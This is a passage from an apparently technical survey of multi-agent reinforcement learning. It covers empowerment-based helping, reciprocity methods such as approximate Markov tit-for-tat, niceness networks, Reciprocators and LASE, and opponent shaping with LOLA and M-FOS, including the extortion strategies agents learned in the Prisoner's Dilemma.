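In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an agent to help another agent, the leader, by giving the leader more choice. They justified this with theoretical work showing that, for most reward functions, the best policies tend to keep options open. More choice should therefore help with most goals, though it may not help with a particular one.

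They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Discrete choice | The number of states the leader can reach in n steps |
| Entropic choice | The entropy of the leader's state after n steps |
| Immediate choice | The entropy of the leader's next action |

Entropy is high when many outcomes are about equally likely and low when one is nearly certain. The altruistic agent maximises the discounted sum of the leader's choice over time. Entropic choice takes the altruistic agent's own actions as given, so the agent cannot raise its score just by moving unpredictably. An agent can estimate all three measures by watching the leader. Computing the leader's empowerment would also require a simulator and knowledge of the leader's possible actions.

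In one gridworld, the leader could reach an apple only if the altruistic agent stood on a switch that held a door open. The altruistic agent learned to stand on the switch when it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. In another game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader collected almost as many apples with an altruistic agent rewarded for how much immediate choice the leader had as with an agent that shared the leader's reward.

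Franzmeyer and colleagues also placed three altruistic agents in a game of tag. The agents learned to shield the leader, and its pursuers caught it less often than when the agents shared the leader's reward. This may be because the leader is rarely caught, which gives the agents few events to learn from, while its choice changes at every step. In a game without movement, an agent distributed three kinds of supplies to two consumers with different tastes. About 7% to 8% of the consumers' attempts to use a supply failed, compared with 8% when the agent knew the consumers' rewards and 34% when it distributed supplies at random.

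In the apple and tag games, however, the training program computed the leader's choice directly from the leader's policy. The results therefore show what the objective can achieve when the estimate is right, but not how well an agent could estimate the leader's choice by watching the leader.

A helper that maximised immediate choice would also favour a leader that does not know where to go over one that does. A leader that is equally likely to move in any of four directions has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39. A leader that has found its apple and moves towards it with probability 0.97, and in each other direction with probability 0.01, has an entropy of 0.17.

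### Empowerment in groups

When several agents share an environment, one agent's freedom can reduce another's control. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, model this by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and everyone else's actions as interference. If an agent wants to control a single quantity, such as an angle, their formula reduces to

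E = ½ ln(1 + signal / (noise + interference))

An agent with a signal of 3 and noise of 1 has an empowerment of 0.69 nats, which drops to 0.35 if a co-player adds interference of 2. The best use of each agent's limited strength depends on what the others do, so the method updates the agents in turn until none can gain by changing. An egoistic agent then moves to increase its own empowerment, and an altruistic agent moves to increase that of a chosen co-player.

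The first experiment used two pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one swung upright and held the weaker one down. When they had similar strength, both could stand upright, although each usually had less empowerment than an agent that dominated its partner. When one agent was altruistic, its partner got upright over a much wider range of strengths than when both were egoistic.

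The second experiment used a flock of 125 agents that tend to turn the way their neighbours are heading. Without empowerment, the whole flock ended up flying in one direction and each agent lost control over its heading. Egoistic agents avoided this by splitting into two streams that flew in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 in which every other agent maximised one leader's empowerment, the followers lined up with each other while the leader flew the opposite way. The leader gained control over its heading, and the followers gave up some of theirs.

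The agents in these experiments had no task, so the results show how empowerment spreads through a group but not whether it makes any agent better off. The method also needs a mathematical model of the whole system's dynamics.

### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot that helps a person by increasing that person's empowerment does not need to infer the person's goals. Earlier studies of this idea mostly had one assistant and one human. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander. On a 5 × 5 grid, a simulated user and a simulated bystander walked to goals that kept moving, and an assistant could shift boxes that stood in their way. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to help the user reach an inferred goal. The bystander counted as disempowered if it had less empowerment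 than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

| What the assistant could do | Maximised the user's empowerment | Pursued the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

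Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, and others created a bottleneck and stayed in it. The 96% figure came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because their calculations already assumed the bystander would move at random.

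Most of the other rates are harder to interpret. The paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no consistent effect on the bystander might still have a rate of around 50%. Some failures to help also count as losses, because the baseline is a random assistant. In one layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The trained assistant left the box alone because moving it did nothing for the user, while a random assistant would sometimes have moved it.

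One remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. As with other social preferences, somebody has to choose how to weight each agent's empowerment, and the method requires knowing what actions each bystander can take.

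### When more options do not help

In one of Franzmeyer and colleagues' own experiments, increasing the leader's choice hurt the leader. The leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, the altruistic agent stood in the entrance and kept the leader out. For example, if the leader could reach eight places within a few steps from the open room but only two from inside the corridor, its discrete choice would be four times higher in the room, even though its only goal, the apple, was in the corridor.

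A longer horizon solved the problem here. With enough steps, the leader can enter the corridor and come out again, so leaving the corridor open adds to the places the leader can reach. But even with a longer horizon, the helper does not know which places matter. For example, a person who needs a particular medicine is better off with access to the one room where it is kept than to eight empty rooms.

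New options can also be harmful. In Klassen and colleagues' experiment with the expired food, opening the cupboard gave the human a new option, and taking it made the human ill. A fully informed person with good judgement could ignore a bad option, but the people a robot meets may lack information or make mistakes. A new option may also let one person hurt another, as when a stronger agent gains control by holding a weaker one down.

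Some harms leave a person's options intact. A robot that bumps into people may cause pain without changing where they can go afterwards, and neither empowerment nor the three measures of choice would register this harm.

For harms that restrict people, empowerment has an advantage over penalties based on the robot's own options. A robot that measured the empowerment of someone in a wheelchair would detect the effect of parking a trolley across the ramp. It would not need information about where the person wanted to go, as long as it modelled the person as unable to climb the steps.

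## Reciprocity: helping others without being exploited

An agent that always values others' gains will keep helping a co-player that never helps it back. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Against a defector, an agent that adds the other player's payoff to its own values cooperation at 0 + 4 = 4 and defection at 1 + 1 = 2. It therefore cooperates in every round and gets nothing, and the defector has no reason to change.

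In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiments with the game Coins, an agent trained to maximise the pair's total reward earned 58 points less against a selfish partner than a selfish agent would have earned in its place. The partner earned 41 points more by being selfish than it would have by cooperating. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) point out in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* that agents with a fixed concern for others can limit the harm they cause but cannot restrain other agents.

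A reciprocating agent makes its help conditional on how its co-player treats it. To do this, it has to estimate how the co-player's actions affect its own return, and usually also how its actions affect the co-player.

### Tit-for-tat in games over time

Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it starts by cooperating, retaliates against defection, forgives once the partner cooperates again, and is easy to understand.

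In a game like Coins, no single action counts as cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's version, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, therefore judges a partner by the value of what it does:

1. Before play, two pairs of policies learn by self-play. The cooperative pair maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and each member of the selfish pair maximises its own.
2. During play, the agent starts with its cooperative policy. After each action a₂ by the partner, it computes a debit, D = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, a₂*). Here Q₂ is the partner's expected return if both cooperate from then on, and a₂* is the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen.
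3. The agent adds up the debits. When the total passes a threshold, it plays the selfish policy for k steps, with k long enough for the partner to lose more than it gained.
4. It then goes back to cooperating, with the total reset to zero.

The table compares this agent with three others in Coins:

| Agent | Reward with its own kind | Reward against a selfish partner, relative to a selfish agent's | What a partner gains by cooperating |
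|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Selfish forever after any deviation | 2 | 0 | −59 |

The agent in the last row compares its partner's actions with the ones it expected. If the partner takes a different but equally harmless route to its own coin, the agent treats this as defection and soon becomes permanently selfish. An agent that keeps debits avoids this mistake because the partner gains nothing from a harmless detour. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against each fixed agent. It learned to exploit the one that always cooperated and to cooperate with the one that kept debits.

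The method needs both players' rewards during training, and in these experiments it estimated debits by simulating the game. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) add in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that there may be no single cooperative policy to compare a partner with. In Cleanup, the most productive groups have some agents cleaning while others eat, so whether an agent should clean depends on what the rest are doing.

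### The niceness network

Eccles and colleagues' own agents learn what helps and harms them while they play. Some of the agents, the innovators, are ordinary selfish learners. The others, the imitators, get an extra reward for treating an innovator as well or as badly as it treats them. An imitator works as follows:

1. It learns two functions of the innovator's state and action, V(s) and Q(s, a). Both predict the imitator's own return.
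2. It scores each of the innovator's actions by its niceness, n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). This is how much the action improves the return that the imitator can expect.
3. It adds the scores up in a total that fades over time, N = Σᵢ γᵗ⁻ⁱ n(sᵢ, aᵢ).
4. It applies the same two functions to its own states and actions, which gives a second total, and receives the extra reward −(N_imitator − N_innovator)².

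In Coins, the trained network gave an innovator's action an average niceness of −0.35 when the innovator took a coin of the imitator's colour, and about zero when it took one of its own. Suppose both agents' niceness totals start at zero and the innovator takes a coin of the imitator's colour. The gap of 0.35 lowers the imitator's reward by about 0.12, before a rescaling step, and the imitator can close the gap by taking a coin of the innovator's colour. If the totals fade by 10% per step (γ = 0.9), the innovator's total is only −0.12 after ten steps and the penalty has almost gone. A larger γ makes the penalty last longer.

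Step 4 works only if the innovator and the imitator have the same actions, the same kind of observations and the same payoffs. This is because the network learns how the innovator's actions affect the imitator, and the imitator then uses it to estimate how its own actions affect the innovator. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the coin colours in the innovator's view so that each player saw its own coins in the same colour. The method could not handle agents with different roles, such as a robot that opens doors and a person who walks through them.

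The network's estimates are also unreliable for actions that the innovator rarely takes. To keep the imitator away from such actions, Eccles and colleagues penalised it for departing from an estimate of the innovator's policy.

In Coins, pairs with an imitator earned more than selfish pairs and took fewer of each other's coins, but they did not reach the near-perfect cooperation of approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Eccles and colleagues think switching between two distinct policies gives a partner a clearer signal than gradual matching does.

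The method extends to larger groups, though. In Cleanup and Harvest, one innovator trained with four imitators. In Cleanup, the group cleaned and earned far more than selfish groups. In a typical episode, the innovator went to clean from time to time and several imitators followed. In Harvest, the groups first learned to strip the orchard faster, then recovered as the network learned to recognise sustainable picking. Selfish groups picked their apples on average a tenth of the way through an episode, whereas perfectly even picking would put the average at the halfway point. Imitators that matched a hand-written measure of good behaviour instead of learned niceness did slightly better in Cleanup, and in Harvest they did better after less training.

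Eccles and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered in Cleanup. With only the penalty for departing from the innovator's policy, groups did no better than selfish ones, so copying behaviour is not enough. With only the reward for matching niceness, agents solved the dilemma in some runs but not others. They also kept training several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean, but without imitators. Cleaning and rewards soon fell, so the innovator had been cooperating because of how the imitators responded.

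### Keeping a balance

An imitator only tries to match its co-player. Zhou and colleagues' agents, called Reciprocators, keep an account of who owes whom. They measure the influence of agent i on agent j as

VI(i→j) = Qⱼ(s, a) − (the average of Qⱼ over the actions i might have taken)

This is COMA's counterfactual advantage applied to someone else's return. The Reciprocator adds the co-player's influence on itself to a balance B and subtracts its own influence on the co-player. At each step it receives the extra reward

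B · VI(Reciprocator→co-player)

If the co-player has raised the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, an action that raises the co-player's return by 1.5 earns the Reciprocator an extra reward of 2 × 1.5 = 3 and reduces the balance from 2 to 0.5. If the co-player has instead lowered the Reciprocator's expected return by 2, an action that lowers the co-player's return by 1 earns an extra (−2) × (−1) = 2, so the Reciprocator is rewarded for retaliating until the balance returns to zero.

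In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2, a Reciprocator scored −1.03 per step with a naive learner, which scored −1.06. Two naive learners scored −1.98 each. A co-player trained in advance to extort did a little better than the Reciprocator, scoring −0.98 to the Reciprocator's −1.06. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect their own colours without training against copies of themselves.

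When the agents learned from sampled play, cooperation was unstable. As the naive learner settled into cooperating, its actions became predictable, so they no longer differed from the average and its measured influence fell to zero. The Reciprocator then had little to repay, and its ordinary reward led it to defect until the naive learner began to defect too. The extra reward then pushed it back to cooperation, and the cycle repeated. The niceness score has a similar weakness, since V already includes whatever the innovator usually does. This may be why taking a coin scored only −0.35 even though it makes the imitator lose 2 points.

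Reciprocators must also see the whole state and everyone's rewards, which a niceness network does not need.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

In October 2026, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, published a method for two players that learns from the agent's own reward alone. It predicts how the co-player will respond to each action the agent might take, and then judges the result for the co-player with the agent's own Q-function. Agent i models co-player j in three stages:

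1. An encoder updates a summary of the interaction at every step from the last state and both players' last actions.
2. A second network turns the summary into a Gaussian distribution and draws a latent variable z from it. This variable stands for how the co-player is currently behaving.
3. A third network takes a candidate action aᵢ, the state and z, and gives a probability for each reply by the co-player. Economists call a prediction of this kind a conjecture.

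All three train together to reduce the loss

−log p(aⱼ | aᵢ, s, z) + β · KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(zₜ₋₁, σ²) )

The first term is small when the model gave a high probability to the action j took. The second, weighted by β, keeps the estimate of j's behaviour from changing abruptly between steps.

The agent then adds a term to its Q-function. With âⱼ(aᵢ) as the predicted reply, the cooperative version is

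Q_C(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + w · Q(s, âⱼ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

The second term swaps the agent's action with the co-player's predicted action. It estimates what the co-player will get, assuming that both value outcomes alike. Unlike Empathic DQN, which swaps the two agents' positions, this formula leaves the state unchanged. This makes no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a grid game the formula values the co-player's action as if the agent had taken it from its own position, so the estimate may be poor.

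#### Why the cooperative version needs protection

Morri and colleagues used the payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 from the start of this section. If these stand in for Q-values, cooperating lowers the first term by 1 whatever the co-player does. The effect on the swapped term depends on the prediction:

| Predicted co-player | Swapped term if the agent cooperates | Swapped term if it defects | Agent cooperates if w is above |
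|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Always defects | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Copies the agent | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Does the opposite | 4 | 0 | 1/4 |

An agent with a weight above 1/3 cooperates if it predicts the same reply to both of its actions, whether that reply is cooperation or defection. The agent needs a higher weight to cooperate with a partner that reciprocates than with one that always defects, because a defector gains more from the agent's help. With a weight above 1/2, the agent cooperates whatever it predicts.

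A good model of the co-player therefore does not prevent exploitation. When Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish PPO learner, the agent averaged 0.7 points per round and the PPO learner averaged 3.7. Under complete exploitation, they would have scored 0 and 4.

#### Switching

To retaliate, the agent learns a second policy from the same parts with the sign reversed:

Q_D(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Q(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) − w′ · Q(s, âⱼ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

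This policy treats the co-player's loss as a gain. In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma it defects, as a selfish agent would. The two behave differently in games where an agent can hurt a co-player without benefiting itself.

A running test decides which policy to use. At each step of cooperative play, the agent computes

δₜ = Σₐ π_C(a | s) · Q_C(s, aᵢ, a) − Q_C(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + δₜ)

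The sum is the value the agent would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, π_C. The shortfall δ is positive when the co-player's actual action aⱼ was worth less to the agent than this. When G passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for K steps, then resets G to zero and cooperates again.

Suppose π_C cooperates 90% of the time. The swapped term does not depend on aⱼ, so it cancels. If the agent cooperates and the co-player defects, δ is 0.9 × 3 − 0 = 2.7, and if both cooperate, it is 2.7 − 3 = −0.3. With a threshold of 5, two defections in a row raise G to 5.4 and trigger retaliation. Nine rounds of mutual cooperation offset one defection. Because G cannot fall below zero, a co-player cannot build up credit by cooperating and use it to defect later.

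This test measures what the agent lost from its co-player's deviation, so it works without the co-player's reward. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat instead measures what the co-player gained.

Morri and colleagues tested the switching agent with a PPO learner in three repeated games. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, they used the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both receive that number. Otherwise both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The table gives the two players' combined reward:

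| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | Always-cooperative agent and PPO | Switching agent trained beforehand | Switching agent learning during play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 0.7 + 3.7 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 2.9 + 3.8 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 4.9 + 8.5 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

PPO learners ended in mutual defection when they played each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against the switching agent, the PPO learner almost always cooperated, as the switching agent's score of 5.99 out of 6 shows. This held even when the switching agent had to learn both of its policies during the same games.

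The players do not need identical payoffs. Pairs of agents using the cooperative version also reached the best outcome when one player's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma were changed to 7, −4, 9 and −2. But this change kept the payoffs in the same order, and two players who ranked the outcomes differently would be a harder test, since the swapped term relies on them agreeing.

#### A game that needs coordination

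Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a small version of Cleanup for two agents, in which either can zap the other out of action for five rounds. Each column gives figures for one pairing, and the apples and cleaning are those of a PPO learner:

| | With another PPO learner | With an always-cooperative agent | With a switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples collected | 40 | 100 | 80 |
| Dirt cleaned | 160 | 160 | 189 |
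| Combined reward | 14 ± 5 | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 |

The switching agent punished its partner by zapping it. It attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative agents trained together. The PPO learner responded by cleaning more, but an agent cannot clean while zapped, and the pair earned no more than when the learner was paired with an agent that always cooperated. The ranking is uncertain because the error margins overlap and each figure averages only five runs. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation helps little when the main difficulty is dividing up the work.

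They also restrict the method to two players, where an agent knows who defected and can aim its punishment at that player. In five-player Cleanup, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish one free rider would also leave fewer apples for the other three players.

### Gifts for friendly co-players

Rewards can be easier to aim than punishments. Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, let agents give away part of what they earn. In their 2024 method, LASE, agent i gives co-player j this fraction of its reward at each step:

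wᵢⱼ = [ Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) − Σ π̂(aⱼ′) · Qᵢ(oᵢ, (a₋ⱼ, aⱼ′)) ] / M

The numerator measures how much better j's action was for i than i expected. a₋ⱼ stands for the actions of everyone except j, and the sum runs over the actions aⱼ′ that j might have taken. The agent predicts j's policy π̂ by transforming its own observation into a guess at what j sees. The denominator M is the gap between j's best and worst possible actions for i, multiplied by the number of co-players, so an agent can never give away more than it has. Negative results become zero, so an unfriendly co-player receives neither a gift nor a penalty.

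In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if i expected j to cooperate with probability p and j does so, i gives j a fraction 1 − p of its reward. The gift therefore shrinks as j becomes more reliable, from 80% of i's reward when p is 0.2 to 10% when p is 0.9 and nothing when p is 1. The same weakness made Reciprocators unstable. Pairs of LASE agents settled at a cooperation rate of about 93%.

In a four-agent version of Cleanup, one LASE agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but the other three gave it gifts in return. Equality after gifts was 0.80. Agents trained to maximise the group's total earned more, but their equality was only 0.50. Ordinary selfish learners scored 0.82 because they all earned almost nothing. When Kong and colleagues put a LASE agent with three co-players that followed fixed rules, it gave most to the one that always cleaned, less to the one that acted at random and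 least to the one that only went after apples.

They also placed a single LASE agent among three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to start cleaning, so the LASE agent could collect apples. When an agent trained to maximise the group's total reward took its place, the group earned about as much, but that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. In a larger version of Cleanup with eight agents, LASE groups earned a total reward of 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse groups and 0.1 for selfish groups.

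Agents can give each other gifts only if they share a currency. For example, a delivery robot could pay another company's robot for giving way only if the two companies had set up a means of payment.

### Inferring who else would cooperate

The methods so far react to what a co-player's actions are worth. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, published in June 2025, propose an agent that asks what kind of player would have acted that way. This agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, has the utility

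Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Rⱼ · Bᵢⱼ

where R is a payoff and Bᵢⱼ is the probability, in i's estimate, that j has this same utility function. The agent cares about others to the extent that it believes they would care about it on the same terms.

For example, an agent can give up 1 point to give another player 3, which is worthwhile if 3B > 1. Each agent starts with B = 0.5, so it gives. Suppose the remaining probability is split equally between a selfish type and one that always helps, and players take an unintended action 2% of the time. If the other player also gives, Bayes' rule raises B to 0.66. If the other player keeps its point, B falls to about 0.04 and the first agent stops giving.

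The inference also has to allow for justified retaliation. A player that refuses to help someone who has just refused to help it may be selfish or may be reciprocating, and the right conclusion depends on what that player believed. Tracking beliefs about beliefs about beliefs soon becomes unmanageable, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues give each pair of players a single shared set of beliefs, those an outside observer would form from the events both have seen. In the worst case, when players see different events, an agent may need a separate set for every subset of the group, or 2ᴺ sets for N players.

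They tested the idea in evolutionary simulations, without deep reinforcement learning. Players tended to copy the types of players with high payoffs. Every interaction was a new, randomly generated game with different costs, benefits and number of options, so a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat could not apply. Against selfish and always-helpful types, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type when each pair played at least three games. With nine games per pair, they remained the most common as long as fewer than 30% of actions were errors. In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they displaced tit-for-tat and related strategies under most conditions, and could sustain cooperation at error rates two to three times as high as those strategies could.

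The same agent can cooperate with players it meets only once, if it has watched them deal with others. This cooperation is more fragile. Selfish players took over when players misperceived at least 7.5% of what they observed, because observers formed different opinions of the same player while each assumed that everyone had seen the same thing.

#### Learning to manage a reputation

In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a selfish agent in a population whose members already give according to reputation. In each encounter, a donor decides how much to give, and the recipient then publicly rates the donor. Generosity benefits a selfish learner only indirectly, because its gift changes its rating, which changes how much later donors give it. The learner uses only public observations to model how others give and rate, and computes the gradient of its future reward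 through this whole chain of effects.

The selfish learner reached 99% of the reward available under full cooperation. Four other learning methods settled on giving everyone the same amount whenever the task required treating recipients differently. But the population followed fixed rules that took into account the reputation of the person a donor helped or refused, so the result shows that a selfish learner can adapt to a community's standards, not that a group of learners would develop them.

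### Those who cannot return a favour

Reciprocating agents respond to what others do, but the villagers downstream of Cleanup's river take no actions in the game. A niceness network therefore has nothing to score, the balance of a Reciprocator stays at zero, and LASE never sends a gift. The Bayesian Reciprocator is an exception. Its belief that a player is of its own type stays at 0.5 if it never sees that player act, so if the designer listed the villagers as players and supplied their payoffs, it would keep counting half of every loss they suffered. Yet it gradually stops counting the payoffs of a player that helps everybody unconditionally, because such a player is not of its own type.

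Retaliation can also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. A robot that blocks a corridor to punish another robot also blocks the cleaner behind it. This harm does not appear in two-player games, where the only other player is the one that defected.

Making help conditional protects an agent from exploitation, but bystanders who take no actions in response to the agent cannot exploit it. A designer could therefore give bystanders a fixed weight, as in *Be Considerate*, and make the agent's concern for co-players depend on how they behave. The experiments above involve only co-players, so none of them tests this combination.

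## Anticipating how others will learn

The reciprocating agents of the previous section respond to what a co-player has done, but most do not model how it learns. Every action an agent takes becomes part of the experience its co-players learn from. For example, a delivery robot that always gives way at a doorway teaches other robots to drive straight through. These effects appear in later episodes, so an agent that looks ahead only to the end of the current episode misses them.

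Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how other agents learn or adapt. The influence reward pays an agent for changing what its co-players do next, whatever the result. A shaping agent tries to make them learn behaviour that raises its own return. (Researchers say "opponent" even when both players can gain.)

### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea with a method called learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA. A naive learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its return V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the co-player's next learning step. The update follows in three steps, where ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂:

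1. The agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner with step size η, so that Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).
2. If this step is small, the agent's return afterwards is approximately V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).
3. The agent takes the gradient of this expression with respect to θ₁. Because the co-player learns from how the agent plays, Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ too. Foerster and colleagues treat the factor ∇₂V₁ as a constant here.

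With δ as the agent's own step size, the result is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first two terms are the naive learner's update. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017) explains the last term with two agents, Alice and Bob. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in Bob's policy affects Alice's return, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how Alice's policy affects Bob's learning step. Their product gives the direction in which Alice can change her policy so that Bob's learning step benefits her. Bob's return V₂ appears in the formula only to predict what he will learn, and raising it is not part of Alice's objective.

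### Why LOLA leads to tit-for-tat

A simplified version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the extra term at work. With the payoffs from the first section, each player starts at −2 per round, gains 2 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself. Suppose the co-player cooperates in a fraction q of rounds, regardless of what happened before. The agent cooperates with probability c after the co-player has cooperated and with probability d after it has defected. Leaving aside discounting and the first round, the agent cooperates in a fraction m = qc + (1 − q)d of rounds, and the average rewards are

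V₁ = −2 + 2q − m and V₂ = −2 + 2m − q

The co-player's gradient is 2(c − d) − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if c exceeds d by more than one half. The agent's own gradients are:

| Parameter | Naive part | LOLA's extra part |
|---|---|---|
| c, cooperation after cooperation | −q | +2η(2 − c + d) |
| d, cooperation after defection | −(1 − q) | −2η(2 − c + d) |

A naive agent lowers both c and d and ends up always defecting. The extra term always raises c and lowers d, which moves the agent towards tit-for-tat, where c = 1 and d = 0. If c, d and q all start at 0.5, c rises if η is above 1/8. Once c exceeds d by more than one half, the co-player's selfish learning leads it to cooperate. But with a co-player that always cooperates, the agent keeps c near 1 only if η is above 1/2, because with a smaller η the gain from defecting outweighs the extra term.

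In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients played tit-for-tat 81% of the time and earned −1.06 per step, while naive pairs played it 21% of the time and earned −1.98. When agents estimated the gradients from sampled play, LOLA pairs played tit-for-tat 66% of the time and earned −1.17. In Coins, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. That share fell to about 60% when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its actions.

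### Where LOLA breaks down

LOLA assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes LOLA's failures to agents trying to enforce compliance and expecting each other to respond.

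Anticipating how others will learn can backfire when both agents do it, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head for each other. If only one swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1, but if neither swerves, both lose 100. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that a LOLA agent quickly learns to go straight, which makes most learning co-players swerve. When two LOLA agents played each other, they averaged −86 points each, so they crashed about 86% of the time.

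The second derivatives in ∇₁∇₂V₂ are another problem. This matrix has one entry for every pairing of one agent's parameters with the other's, so two networks with a thousand parameters each need a million entries. Estimates from sampled play are also noisy, so LOLA needs large batches of complete episodes. LOLA also accounts for only one learning step by a co-player, who may take hundreds.

Several later methods fix parts of LOLA. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a more cautious rule that has convergence guarantees. COLA trains both players' update rules so that each correctly accounts for the other. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which makes the result independent of how a network encodes its policy. All three still require knowledge of how the co-player learns.

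### Shaping over many episodes

Lu and colleagues removed that requirement by turning shaping into a game of its own. In model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), a whole episode of the original game counts as a single move:

1. A meta-policy looks at the policies both players used in the last episode, or at a record of how they played.
2. It chooses the agent's policy for the next episode.
3. The players play the episode, and the agent's return becomes the reward for that move.
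4. The co-player learns from the episode by whatever method it uses.
5. After many episodes, 100 in the simpler games, an ordinary learning algorithm improves the meta-policy to raise the total reward.

M-FOS needs neither second derivatives nor the co-player's rewards. It infers how the co-player learns from changes in the co-player. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the method into SHAPER, a single recurrent network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

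#### Extortion

Given a longer horizon, agents learned to exploit their opponents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS earned −0.51 per step against a naive learner, which earned −2.14, less than the −2 it would have got from mutual defection. M-FOS first played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting outright and giving the learner just enough reason to keep cooperating. The learner could not adapt fast enough because each gradient step moved it only part of the way towards its best response.

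M-FOS also rediscovered extortion, a strategy that the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. The simplified game above shows how it works. Suppose the agent cooperates 60% of the time after the co-player cooperates and never after it defects. The gap between c and d is 0.6, just over one half, so the co-player does best by always cooperating. The average rewards are then:

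| Agent's strategy | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect, and the co-player learns to defect | −2 | −2 |
| Tit-for-tat (c = 1, d = 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Extortion (c = 0.6, d = 0) | −0.6 | −1.8 |

The extorting agent gains seven points over mutual defection for every one that the co-player gains. M-FOS learned a policy close to extortion against a co-player that always switched to its best response, and earned −0.71.

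M-FOS could also exploit LOLA agents. Its best version scored −0.73 while LOLA scored −2.09, although a version trained with PPO only matched LOLA's score. Two M-FOS agents trained against each other learned something close to tit-for-tat and scored −1.01. Training them this way from the start was unstable, so Lu and colleagues first paired them with naive learners and gradually replaced these with M-FOS agents.

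### Shaping through a co-player's values

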